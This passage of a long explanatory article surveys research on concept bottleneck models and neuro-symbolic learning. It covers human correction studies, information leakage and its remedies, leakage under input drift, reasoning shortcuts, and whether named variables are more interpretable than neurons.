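People scored two to four percentage points higher when shown the symbols with the answer than when shown the answer alone, but the gain was not statistically significant for either task. People working with the model scored only slightly above the 80 percent the model achieved on its own.

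The results for the model's mistakes are more favorable. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its answer and its symbols were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the answer. The difference was barely significant, and the sparrow experiment found no significant difference of this kind. The email result is the opposite of what happened with the apartments, possibly because six colored boxes are easier to take in than a column of coefficients.

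About a third of the people who could change symbols never did. In the sparrow task, those who did reached 86 percent accuracy, significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. They may simply have been more motivated, although excluding people who changed no symbols made no difference in the email task. Bogani and colleagues conclude that symbols help when the task feels hard, the symbols are easy to recognize, and people actively use them.

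People changed wrong symbols more often than right ones, but they left most of the errors in place. With the sparrows, they changed 33 percent of the symbols that the model had got wrong and 5 percent of those it had got right. With emails, where a symbol like "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion, the figures were 22 and 9 percent. The large gains that Koh and colleagues measured on X-rays came from feeding in the correct value every time.

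In an earlier and much smaller study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), experts did not clearly do better. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images of skin conditions with a model that used 22 symbols, such as "plaque" and "scale". The seven who changed symbols were 78.6 percent accurate, compared with 78.0 percent for the other five. On images where clinicians changed nothing, they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time, although it was right on only 70 percent of the images. Where they changed symbols, they agreed with its original answer 66 percent of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that using the symbols brought trust closer to the model's accuracy. Another possible explanation is that clinicians changed symbols on exactly those images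 where they already disagreed with the model.

The same study had 104 lay people play blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the symbols improved their play, but changing them brought no significant further gain. The changes often made the symbols more accurate without making the model's final answer more accurate, except when the model was poor to begin with. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models weighted the symbols differently from people. Bogani and colleagues note two weaknesses in the design: each group had only 13 players, and players had to adjust yes/no symbols with a sliding scale.

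Symbols may be more useful when the user is the authority on what they mean. Users know whether they are interested in gardening, but a novice birdwatcher has to work out whether a bird's chest counts as striped. Furby and colleagues describe a document recommender that let users edit the symbols representing their interests. These edits improved recommendation accuracy by 20 to 47 percent.

### How much a person can read

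All these experiments used small models, but some were still too big for people to use well. Among participants given a model in the first two apartment experiments, those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting its output, strayed furthest from its predictions on ordinary apartments, and made the largest errors in their own prices. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six symbols to avoid overloading people. Furby and colleagues cite a study in which participants preferred to see no more than 32.

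Specialists can handle more. Caruana and colleagues would show an expert every term of a model with fewer than 100 terms, which includes their 56-term pneumonia model. But the same method produced 4,456 terms when they applied it to hospital readmission data with 3,956 features and nearly 196,000 patients. At one minute per term, the pneumonia model would take about an hour to read and the readmission model more than nine working days. Caruana and colleagues concede that with many terms it becomes "infeasible for experts to examine all terms carefully".

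Caruana and colleagues propose sorting the terms. Often fewer than 100 matter for a single patient, and a doctor can start with those that raise the risk most. This works well for explaining why a patient is at high risk, but badly for finding a fault like the asthma rule, because a term that wrongly lowers the risk ends up at the bottom of the list. Sorting all the terms by their effect on overall accuracy can miss a dangerous term for a rare condition, because it hardly changes the average. Caruana and colleagues also mention ranking terms by their largest effect on any patient, which would catch such a term, and recommend combining several rankings.

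The limit depends on what the reader is trying to do. Weld calls a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in one feature would change its output, and can reliably adjust that response. A formula with thousands of words in it can meet this standard, because a reader can tell from any one word's weight how the output would change if that word were missing. Similarly, following one decision through a balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints takes ten steps. A reader can therefore quickly check a feature they already suspect, even in a huge model, but has to read everything if they don't know what is wrong.

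### Expert auditors

Defenders of readable models can reply that the experiments tested the wrong people. Most participants were lay users who spent a short time on each case, while an auditor would have weeks to study the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that data scientists or domain experts might produce different results. Their own work supports this, because they designed the three-bathroom trap after seeing from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The people who found the Pong and asthma faults also had time, expertise and the freedom to run further tests or question doctors.

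*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which even machine-learning practitioners misjudged models despite having explanations, and often trusted the models too much. Practitioners who reasoned deliberately and had an accurate picture of how the model worked were less prone to this. Kaur and colleagues suggest that every member of a medical team should review a diagnosis alone before the group discusses it. That fits the third apartment experiment, where people who had committed to their own price first were not misled by the formula.

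Experts can also read the same term in different ways. The pneumonia model's graph shows the risk of death rising steeply with age and then dropping after 100, but it doesn't show why. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the drop is an artifact, since the data include very few patients that old. Weld speculates that it is real and that doctors treat patients more aggressively once they reach 100.

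The famous cases are also a biased sample, because people write about the faults they found. Nobody knows how many faults readers have missed. To measure that, researchers could plant known faults in a model and give experts time to look for them, but none of the experiments above did so. Furby and colleagues describe the closest study, in which the inputs had shifted after training so that symbols no longer occurred together in the usual way. Participants looked at examples and predictions and chose which symbols the model should stop using. Removing those symbols worked better than removing symbols at random and only slightly worse than retraining the model on new data. But the experimenters had created the shift and asked for the repair, so participants did not have to notice that anything had changed.

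## Extra information hidden in the symbols

The participants in those experiments had to take each symbol at face value. A box labelled "striped chest" was supposed to hold only the network's estimate of whether the chest was striped. In many concept bottleneck models it also holds other information, because a symbol's value is usually a decimal and the decision stage can use every digit.

The invented hospital's original table gives every heart-failure patient who lives alone a 35 percent risk of readmission. Suppose half of these patients are frail, with a true risk of 50 percent, and half are robust, with a true risk of 20 percent. Frailty is not one of the symbols. If the hospital trains the network and the decision formula together to predict readmissions, the network can learn to output 0.9 for "lives alone" when the note describes a frail patient and 0.7 when it describes a robust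 one. The formula can learn to turn 0.9 into 50 percent and 0.7 into 20 percent. Both 0.9 and 0.7 round to yes, so the nurse sees the same symbols for both patients.

The table's rows for living alone and not living alone are 10 points apart, so if the decimals expressed only uncertainty about whether the patient lives alone, going from 0.7 to 0.9 would change the risk by 2 points. Here it changes the risk by 30 points. Most of that change comes from leakage, meaning that the value for living alone also contains information about frailty.

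Leakage makes the layer harder to read, since the nurse sees two patients with identical symbols and very different risks. It also breaks corrections. Suppose the nurse phones the robust patient, confirms that the patient lives alone, as the screen already showed, and replaces 0.7 with 1. The formula has learned that higher values go with higher risk. If it extends that trend in a straight line, the predicted risk more than triples, to 65 percent.

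### Where the extra information comes from

The usual way of training these models does little to prevent leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that training rewards a symbol's value for containing enough information to recover the label, but doesn't penalize it for containing anything else. Even a value that encoded the whole image would meet this requirement. When designers also train the network to get the final answer right, that training encourages it to keep any extra information that improves the answer.

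Almudévar and colleagues measured this by withholding one property of each image from the list of symbols. They then tested how much the model's internal values, added to the true symbols, helped a second network guess that property. In one set of images, the task was to identify an object's shape, and the withheld property was its horizontal position. The internal values of an ordinary bottleneck model removed 28 percent of the uncertainty about this position, compared with 35 percent for a network with no symbols. They also removed 7 percent of the uncertainty about the vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task, so some extra information stays in the symbols even when it brings no benefit.

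### How to measure leakage

A simple test compares the model with the best that anyone could do using the true symbols. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible from the true symbols, 0)

If the true symbols allow at most 80 percent accuracy and the model reaches 88 percent, the leakage is 8 percentage points. The model must have got the extra accuracy from something other than the named content of its symbols.

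Kalampalikis and colleagues found a much larger gap with pictures of clothing. Their eight symbols were broad categories such as "tops", which can't separate a T-shirt from a pullover or a shirt, so the true symbols allowed only 60 percent accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91 percent, which means 31 points of leakage. Its predicted symbols were 97 percent accurate, so checking them against the labels would have revealed little wrong. But as the researchers replaced more of them with the true symbols, the model's accuracy fell to about 60 percent.

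However, Λ misses a lot of extra information. If the true symbols completely determine the answer, as with the standard set of 112 bird symbols, the ceiling is 100 percent and Λ is always zero. Λ can also be zero because a model makes enough other mistakes to stay under the ceiling. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut the bird symbols to 22. A simple formula using the true values of those 22 was 85 percent accurate. A concept embedding model, which replaces each symbol's single number with a long list of numbers, reached 65 percent, so its Λ is zero. Yet a model restricted to yes/no symbols reached only 48 percent, and the extra information the lists can hold probably explains much of the difference.

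Other measures quantify the extra information directly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculates how much more information a predicted symbol carries about the answer than its true value does, and how much more two predicted symbols carry about each other. On the first measure, an ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098. An energy-based design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and bypasses its symbols. On one dataset, Almudévar and colleagues found about as much extra information in the internal values of the same type of model as in an ordinary network. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the decision depends on the symbols.

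### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct fix is to round each symbol to yes or no before the decision stage receives it. In the hospital example, 0.7 and 0.9 would both become 1, and the information about frailty would disappear. Rounding does not fully solve the problem if designers still train both stages together, because the network could learn to output a false yes for "lives alone" whenever a frail patient lives with family. Someone who checked the symbol would at least be able to see that error.

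Another remedy is to train the two stages separately, as in Koh and colleagues' independent version. The decision stage is then not trained on the network's decimals, so it can't learn to use extra information hidden in them.

Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict the connections instead. A designer draws a graph of which symbols may affect which answers, and the software removes all other links. For example, the answer "T-shirt" may depend on the symbol "tops" but not on the decimals of "shoes". In the clothing task, this cut leakage from 30 points to zero. Making competing symbols share a total probability of 1, without restricting their links, cut it to 8 points.

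The most technical remedy is an information-bottleneck penalty, a training term that discourages surplus information in the symbols. The version by Almudévar and colleagues adds a second prediction, from the true symbol back to the network's internal value. In practice, the penalty is the squared distance between that value and a fixed target, such as +3 for every yes and −3 for every no. If a frail and a robust patient both live alone, the penalty would pull their internal values for that symbol toward the same number. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) instead penalizes an estimate of the total information that the symbols contain about the image.

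The table compares the accuracy of these remedies with that of leakier models. The yes/no figures for full lists come from *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026). For the shortened lists, the leakier model is the concept embedding model that Marcou and colleagues tested.

| Remedy | Task | Leakier model | With the remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no symbols | Birds, full list | 67.5% | 67.3% | Park |
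| Yes/no symbols | Objects in 100 classes | 39.3% | 38.0% | Park |
| Yes/no symbols | Birds, 22 symbols | 64.8% | 47.9% | Marcou and colleagues |
| Yes/no symbols | Animals, 9 symbols | 91.9% | 68.2% | Marcou and colleagues |
| Separate training | Birds, full list | 70.8% | 63.9% | Galliamov and colleagues |
| Separate training | Animals, full list | 87.6% | 85.2% | Galliamov and colleagues |
| Restricted links | Clothing, 8 symbols | 90.3% | 57.3% | Kalampalikis and colleagues |
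| Penalty, strictest setting | Birds, partial list | 77.6% | 73.5% | Almudévar and colleagues |
| Penalty, strictest setting | Object shapes | 99.9% | 24.9% | Almudévar and colleagues |
| Penalty on total information | Birds, full list | 70.8% | 72.7% | Galliamov and colleagues |

How much accuracy the model loses when leakage is removed depends mostly on whether the list of symbols covers what the task requires. Accuracy falls by zero to about seven points with a full list, but can fall by more than 20 with a short one. Object shapes are the extreme case, because the available symbols reveal little about shape. About three-quarters of the model's accuracy there came from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the drop should not count as a loss, because it shows that the predictions now rely less on unnamed information, but a hospital that needed the predictions might still consider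 it one.

Their penalty can also be set more loosely. On the object shapes, the loosest setting cut the measured leakage from 28 to 11 percent and kept accuracy at 93 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, even the strictest setting reduced leakage only from 18.5 to 17.6 percent and lowered accuracy by three points.

Galliamov and colleagues report the best combination, with higher accuracy and less leakage. On birds, their penalty cut an impurity score, which measures how much individual symbols reveal about other symbols, from 4.7 to 2.0. Accuracy gains were less consistent on animals, where some versions of the model lost up to about a point. When the researchers removed the most informative half of the bird symbols, the score rose to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.3 with it, so the missing symbols mattered far more than the penalty. It is unclear why the penalty works.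 It is meant to reduce the information the symbols contain about the image, but in their experiments the ordinary bottleneck models compressed the image more than the penalized ones did.

Park's results suggest that yes/no symbols need not reduce accuracy when the list of symbols is good. Models with yes/no symbols usually lose accuracy partly because they treat the symbols as independent. Birds with a black crown usually have a black throat, for example, and Park's model represents this with a set of typical profiles, each a likely combination of symbols. It estimates how well each profile fits the image and averages over them. With yes/no symbols, the model reached 72.4 percent accuracy on birds, about five points more than the ordinary model that uses decimals. When a user corrects one symbol, the model gives more weight to the profiles that match the correction, which updates the other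 symbols.

### The case for keeping some leakage

No hospital can list everything that affects readmission. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete lists are normal, and that when a list is incomplete, a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. In the example above, the leaky model made better decisions than the table. It gave the robust patients a risk of 20 percent, below the threshold for a call, and the frail patients a risk of 50 percent.

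Espinosa Zarlenga's proposal is to keep the extra information but store it where corrections can't damage it. Write *I*(*A*; *B* | *C*) for the information that *A* gives about *B* when *C* is already known. Let *X* be the input, *Y* the answer, *C* the true symbols and *R* the hidden channel, the part of the model's internal values that corrections leave alone. Leakage is "benign" if it meets two conditions:

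Sufficiency: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)

Localization: *I*(*Y*; *C̄ᵢ* | *Rᵢ*, *Ĉ₋ᵢ*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *Cᵢ* | *C₋ᵢ*)

Sufficiency means that the hidden channel contains all the information in the input that helps predict the answer but is missing from the symbols. Localization means that everything symbol *i* contributes to the answer is in *C̄ᵢ*, the part of its value that a correction overwrites. (*Ĉ₋ᵢ* stands for the model's values for all the other symbols, and *C₋ᵢ* for their true values.) In the hospital example, frailty would get its own unnamed number, and "lives alone" would record only whether the patient lives alone. The nurse could then overwrite "lives alone" without changing the information about frailty.

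To make a model respond to corrections, designers add a training term that measures the error in its final answer when all the symbols are set to their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on a model that identified birds using 22 symbols and 500 unnamed numbers. The model was 73 percent accurate, compared with 48 percent for an independently trained model without the extra numbers. Its symbols were about as accurate as the other model's, and correcting them improved its answers. Without the extra term, several leaky designs barely responded to corrections.

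The two models also seemed to use their symbols in a similar way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra training term, the average was 2.0.

These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but they are weaker evidence that the model is still readable. The five largest weights may match while hundreds of small weights on unnamed numbers add up to a large effect, and those numbers made the model 25 points more accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, no model can fully explain its predictions, leaky or not. Still, a nurse with the four-line table can recompute the risk from the two symbols, even if the result is inaccurate, while the leaky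 model gives the nurse a better estimate but no way to reconstruct it.

### When a partial correction makes things worse

The extra training term optimizes the model for the case where someone has corrected every symbol, but real users correct only a few. In the sparrow and email experiments by Bogani and colleagues, people left most of the wrong symbols uncorrected.

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, published *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, which examines what happens when only some of the symbols are corrected. They call a set of corrections harmful if it raises the model's average error above its level with no corrections. They proved that this can happen even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency nearly holds. For any rate of symbol errors below one half, however small, they can construct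 a case where a set of corrections raises the expected squared error by as much as they like.

The proof relies on how the decision stage combines symbols with the hidden channel. Suppose the hospital's network often marks care-home residents as living alone, and the hidden channel takes a particular value for notes from care homes. The decision stage learns that this value together with "lives alone" means low risk, because staff look after the patient. If a nurse then correctly changes "lives alone" to no, the hidden channel keeps its value, and the decision stage receives a combination that was rare in training, so its output may be far off.

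Verghese and colleagues also tested bird models with 80 lists of 50 symbols, correcting the symbols in 512 random orders. Once all 50 were correct, the extra training term worked as intended, and the average error was lower than with no corrections. But 91.2 percent of the orders passed through at least one harmful state on the way. A further training term, which penalizes any single correction that increases the error, reduced this to 51.4 percent. Accuracy before any correction stayed at about 78 percent throughout. Corrections did more harm when the listed symbols explained less about the species.

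The share of harmful orders makes the harm sound worse than it is, because it counts any increase in average error, however small. With the first training term alone, the average error rose by only 0.0054 at the worst point in an order, compared with 0.0198 when all the symbols were corrected in models trained with neither term. The harm to individual cases can be larger than the average, though. The orders were also random, whereas a nurse would probably start with the symbols that look wrong.

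Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that benign leakage alone can't guarantee useful corrections, because they also depend on how the decision stage uses the symbols. The new results show that adding the recommended training term doesn't guarantee them either. Marcou and colleagues take another approach. Their model learns which variables in the hidden channel tend to vary with which symbols, and adjusts those variables when a user changes a symbol. On birds with 22 symbols, it was 68 percent accurate before any corrections and over 90 percent accurate when all the symbols were correct. It still needed the training term. Without it, corrections had almost no effect when the model had 500 hidden variables. They did not test whether correcting only some of the symbols could do harm.

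### Leakage poisoning

A hidden channel can work well on familiar data and fail when the inputs change. Suppose the hospital adopts a new template for its notes, which makes both the symbols and the hidden channel unreliable. A nurse reads the new notes and corrects both symbols. This fully repairs the decision in a model without leakage, because the decision stage receives only the corrected symbols. In a leaky model, the hidden channel still distorts the risk estimate, and the nurse cannot see or correct it.

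Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, named this problem and tested it on six image tasks. One bird task and one animal task used the full lists of symbols, and a second version of each used a random 25 percent of the bird symbols and 10 percent of the animal symbols. The other two tasks involved recognizing faces with six symbols and everyday objects with 143 machine-generated symbols. The main test corrupted the images with "salt and pepper" noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The researchers also tried blurring, lower resolution, geometric distortion, and a switch from handwritten digits to color photographs of digits. All of these are covariate drift, because they change the images but not the correct answers.

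Leaky models did well on clean images. With the reduced list of bird symbols, a concept embedding model was 74 percent accurate and an ordinary bottleneck model 56 percent. Noise in 5 percent of the pixels cut the embedding model's accuracy to 24 percent. A person can still recognize a black wing in a slightly noisy picture and correct the symbol, but even when the researchers corrected every symbol, the embedding model remained much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. With the same corrections, ordinary bottleneck models were equally accurate on both. A correction in these models replaces the symbol's value with a fixed number, so after enough corrections nothing from the noisy image affects the prediction.

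Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard, that after a user corrects some symbols, any such model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that has only those symbols. Most leaky designs failed this standard on noisy images, so a user could have made more accurate predictions from the corrected symbols alone.

Their own design, MixCEM, partly closes the hidden channel when the network seems unsure. It represents each symbol as a fixed part, the same for every image, plus a leaky part specific to the image:

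representation = fixed part + (1 − *H*(*p*)) × leaky part

Here *p* is the predicted probability of the symbol, and *H*(*p*) is its entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and approaches 0 as *p* nears 0 or 1. At *p* = 0.99 about 92 percent of the leaky part gets through, at 0.9 about half, and at 0.5 none. This relies on unfamiliar images making the network less certain, as they did in the noise experiments.

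On clean images, MixCEM was at worst about two points less accurate than the best leaky model. On noisy images, corrections helped it much more. With the reduced animal list, its accuracy after corrections was up to about 48 percent higher than the concept embedding model's, and up to 41 percent higher than that of a version trained to respond to corrections. It usually met the minimum standard, except on the everyday objects and briefly on the faces, where the symbol labels were unreliable. It was also more robust in Koh and colleagues' test with shuffled bird backgrounds, where it beat the correction-trained version by more than ten points when the list was incomplete and all symbols were corrected.

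MixCEM still depends on the network being uncertain when drift makes it wrong. If the hospital's new template made the network confidently wrong, with *p* near 0 for every patient who lives alone, the channel would stay almost fully open. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also note that nobody can correct a symbol if the drift has made the input unreadable to people too. None of their tests involved concept drift. If a new heart drug has made the risks in the table too high, correcting every symbol will still give the wrong risk, with or without leakage.

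## Right answers from wrongly learned symbols

A leaky symbol usually still tracks the thing it names, but a network can also tie a symbol to the wrong thing entirely without losing accuracy.

Suppose a hallway has one lamp and a switch at each end. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, a rule logicians call exclusive-or. A neural network maps photos of the switches to two symbols, one for each switch, and the rule is then applied to the symbols to work out whether the lamp is on. The training labels record only whether the lamp is on. Now suppose the network learns both symbols backwards, so that it marks each switch as up when it is down and as down when it is up.

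| Actual switches | Network's symbols | Lamp according to the rule | Actual lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | down, down | off | off |
| up, down | down, up | on | on |
| down, up | up, down | on | on |
| down, down | up, up | off | off |

The system always gets the lamp right, but every explanation it gives is false. More photos wouldn't help, because the table already covers every possible case. Correcting a symbol can even make the answer wrong. If the first switch is up and the second is down, the network outputs "down, up". If someone then fixes only the first symbol, the output becomes "up, up", and the system wrongly reports that the lamp is off.

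### What counts as a reasoning shortcut

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as an assignment of symbols that meets two conditions:

*L*(*p*) = max *L* and *p*(*c* | *x*) ≠ *p**(*c* | *x*)

*L* measures how well the system predicts the training answers, *p*(*c* | *x*) is the network's distribution over symbols for a given input, and *p** is the true distribution. The network has therefore reached the best possible score with the wrong symbols. Neither longer training nor more examples of the same kind can fix this.

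Digit addition, the main demonstration of DeepProbLog, has the same weakness. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives a training set with two examples: images of a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. A network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. Both sums would be right, but the network would answer 7 when given images of a 4 and a 2. Adding two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, rules out every reading except the correct one.

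The 2023 paper also shows how to count the readings that fit. Write *g* for a true combination of symbols, β for the rule that turns symbols into an answer, and α for a way of translating true combinations into predicted ones. The number of translations that give only right answers is

Σ_α 1[β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data]

One of these is the correct reading, and the rest are shortcuts. For the lamp, each of the four combinations shares its answer with one other, so the network can read each combination either correctly or as the other one with the same answer. That makes 2⁴ = 16 readings, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each switch separately, only the correct reading and the one that inverts both switches remain.

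Shortcuts are possible whenever several combinations of symbols lead to the same answer. This is hard to avoid, since two yes/no symbols have four combinations and a yes/no decision has only two outcomes. Shortcuts are also possible with the hospital's original table, even though each row has a different risk, because the network can assign probabilities to the symbols. A patient with heart failure who lives with family has a risk of 25 percent. A network trained only on readmissions could mark such patients as certainly living alone, with a 50 percent chance of heart failure. The table would then average the two risks for patients living alone, 15 and 35 percent, and return the correct 25 percent from incorrect symbols.

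### Pedestrians and red lights

In a driving example from the 2023 paper, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops the car whenever it should. By the formula above, 27 ways of reading the two symbols satisfy the rule, even if the training data include every combination of pedestrian and red light. The network must read a clear road correctly, but it can read each of the three situations that require a stop as any of the three.

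The error becomes dangerous when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine engineers reusing the network in an autonomous ambulance, which is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when a pedestrian is in the road, because the network has labeled the pedestrian a red light.

A change in the surroundings can also expose a wrongly learned symbol, even if the rule stays the same. If the training footage showed pedestrians only at red lights, a network could stop correctly every time without detecting pedestrians. It would then fail to stop when someone stepped out under a green light.

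### How often networks learn shortcuts

The experiments in the 2023 paper cover three designs: DeepProbLog, logic tensor networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth, and the semantic loss, which only penalizes rule violations during training. One task was to tell whether the number of 1s among three bits was odd, and another was to add two handwritten digits. The training data for both tasks included every combination.

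The researchers trained each design until they had 30 models that fit the data almost perfectly, then checked the models' symbols. Every model had learned a shortcut on the bits. On the digits, 97 percent of the DeepProbLog models had learned one, as had 83 percent of the semantic loss models and 100 percent of the logic tensor networks.

Shortcuts also appeared with footage of real driving, where a DeepProbLog model used 21 symbols to choose among four actions. The model's F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses and reaches 100 when there are neither, was 71 on the actions and 39 on the symbols. For some actions, the model had merged all the true combinations of symbols into one.

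These are benchmark tasks in which the networks mostly learned from final answers alone. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 overview that it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in deployed systems. The X-ray and bird models of Koh and colleagues had labels for every symbol, which protects much better against shortcuts.

### Remedies and their limits

Making the network process each object separately cut the share of models with shortcuts to zero in the three-bit and digit tasks. A network that receives both digits at once can output any pair with the right sum, but one that receives a single digit has to give it the same value in every sum. In the lamp example, a network that processes one switch at a time can still invert every reading without changing the answer, whereas inverting all three bits in the three-bit task would change it. Separate processing is also hard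 to apply to a street scene, where other software must first find each pedestrian in the image.

Separate processing is not enough when the training data have gaps. The researchers trained models on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, with even digits always paired with even digits and odd with odd. Without further remedies, the three designs scored between 85 and 99 on the sums and below 1 on the digits. The table gives the F1 scores for the digits after adding other remedies. "Reconstruction" means the network must redraw the image from its symbols and extra variables for handwriting style. "Spreading" penalizes the network for using only a few of the available digit values.

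| Added remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Spreading | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for symbols | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and spreading | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy worked well for any of the three designs, but combining remedies worked for two of them. Reconstruction fails on its own because it only stops the network from merging different digits. A network that consistently swaps 4 and 6 can still reconstruct both.

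Labels are the most direct remedy, but a flexible network can still predict the right symbols for the combinations that people labelled and the wrong ones for the rest. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination. On the driving footage, labels raised the F1 score for symbols from 39 to about 60 but lowered the score for actions from 71 to 68. They helped little with left turns, because many of the relevant labels were wrong.

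The 2026 overview describes a variant that needs less labeling, in which people label a few typical examples of each symbol and the network compares new inputs with them. This works only if the network represents examples of the same symbol similarly. Designers can also get labels from a large pretrained model, much as Feng and colleagues have a language model answer questions about each patient. Pretraining on very large datasets probably prevents some shortcuts, but the overview cites evidence that such models can misidentify even basic visual properties.

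Training on several tasks at once leaves fewer possible meanings for the symbols, because the same meanings must work for every task. Models trained on sums alone, with three pairs of digits, had an F1 score of zero for the digits. Those trained on products alone scored between 38 and 78, and those trained on both scored at least 98.

The second task has to be well chosen. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, the network could also learn to tell whether the first digit is larger. That excludes the wrong reading described earlier, but not one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Learning products as the second task works better. A network could still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, because neither sums nor products depend on the order of the digits, although Marconato and colleagues write that only the correct reading remains. One more example, such as 5 + 3 = 8, rules this out.

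Tighter rules can help too. If the rules forbid red and green lights at the same time, a network that labels pedestrians as red lights will violate them whenever someone walks out under a green light. But this doesn't work for addition, because tightening its rule would turn it into a different operation.

When shortcuts remain, a system can at least show which symbols are doubtful. A single network is usually confident even when its symbols are wrong, so a method called bears trains five to ten networks on the same task and pushes them toward different readings of the symbols. For the lamp, some networks would learn the switches correctly and others upside down, so their average would be close to 0.5 for each switch.

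The averaged system must track whole combinations of symbols, because the independence assumption that van Krieken and colleagues criticized would rule out this kind of uncertainty. People can use the uncertainty to decide which symbols to label first, but it doesn't repair any of them.

All these remedies are for systems with fixed rules. A model that also learns its rule, as concept bottleneck models do, can get the rule wrong too. In an example from the overview, a model must determine whether the sum of two digits is odd, but the training data include no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. The model could correctly recognize odd and even digits, code them as 1 and 0, and learn to subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every pair in the training data but −1 for the missing kind. Labels for the symbols would not reveal this error, although someone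 who read the rule might notice it.

### Proving that no shortcut exists

Ideally, designers would prove before training that their rules allow only one reading of the symbols. In April 2026, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino showed in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* how hard this is in general. They studied systems in which each network output should stand for exactly one symbol value, and asked whether the rules allow any assignment of values to outputs other than the intended one.

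They proved that deciding whether a set of rules admits no shortcut is coNP-complete. A shortcut can be checked quickly once found, but showing that none exists means ruling out every alternative, which is as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every set of rules. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is at least as hard, and finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes them all is NP-hard.

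Some simpler tests are unreliable. For example, a designer might check that swapping any two values breaks a rule, but this can miss rearrangements of more than two values. Suppose three outputs should stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each value to be one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Every swap breaks a rule, but the orders 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy all the rules.

These results describe the worst case, and small systems are manageable. Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that searches for shortcuts and tested it on eight benchmark tasks with up to 21 outputs. It took about half a second or less on each, though it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts, a limit both driving tasks reached. Two tasks had no shortcuts as long as every value belonged to exactly one output.

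The program can also remove shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. For the four tasks with handwritten digits, one or two such constraints were enough. One driving task needed 21, one for every output. The other driving task still had shortcuts at the end. The driving tests used only a handful of artificial examples, so a full training set might rule out more shortcuts.

A few well-chosen labels can be enough to identify the correct assignment of symbols. In one example, four outputs should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rules require only that the first and fourth add up to 3 and that the second and third do too. Eight assignments satisfy these rules. Labeling the first output as 0 leaves two of them, and also labeling the second as 1 leaves only the correct one.

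### Is a named variable easier to interpret than a neuron?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a more general objection in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). A small causal diagram might show that rain or a sprinkler makes the sidewalk wet and that a wet sidewalk is slippery. The names make the diagram look easy to interpret, but the model would make the same calculations if "rain" and "sprinkler" were replaced with random strings.

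Wentworth sees interpretability as connecting a model's internal variables to things in the world. Someone who wants to know whether a neuron detects trees has to test what activates it, and a variable called "tree" needs the same test. The name may even do harm, because it makes people think they already know what the variable represents, whereas with an unlabelled neuron it is obvious that they don't.

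One of several replies defending symbolic models was that people usually build them by hand, choosing what each variable means and making sure it fits. On this view, learning makes a system opaque, and a neural network would be readable too if someone had designed every neuron. This argument applies better to the old expert systems than to symbolic layers, whose symbols come from a trained network.

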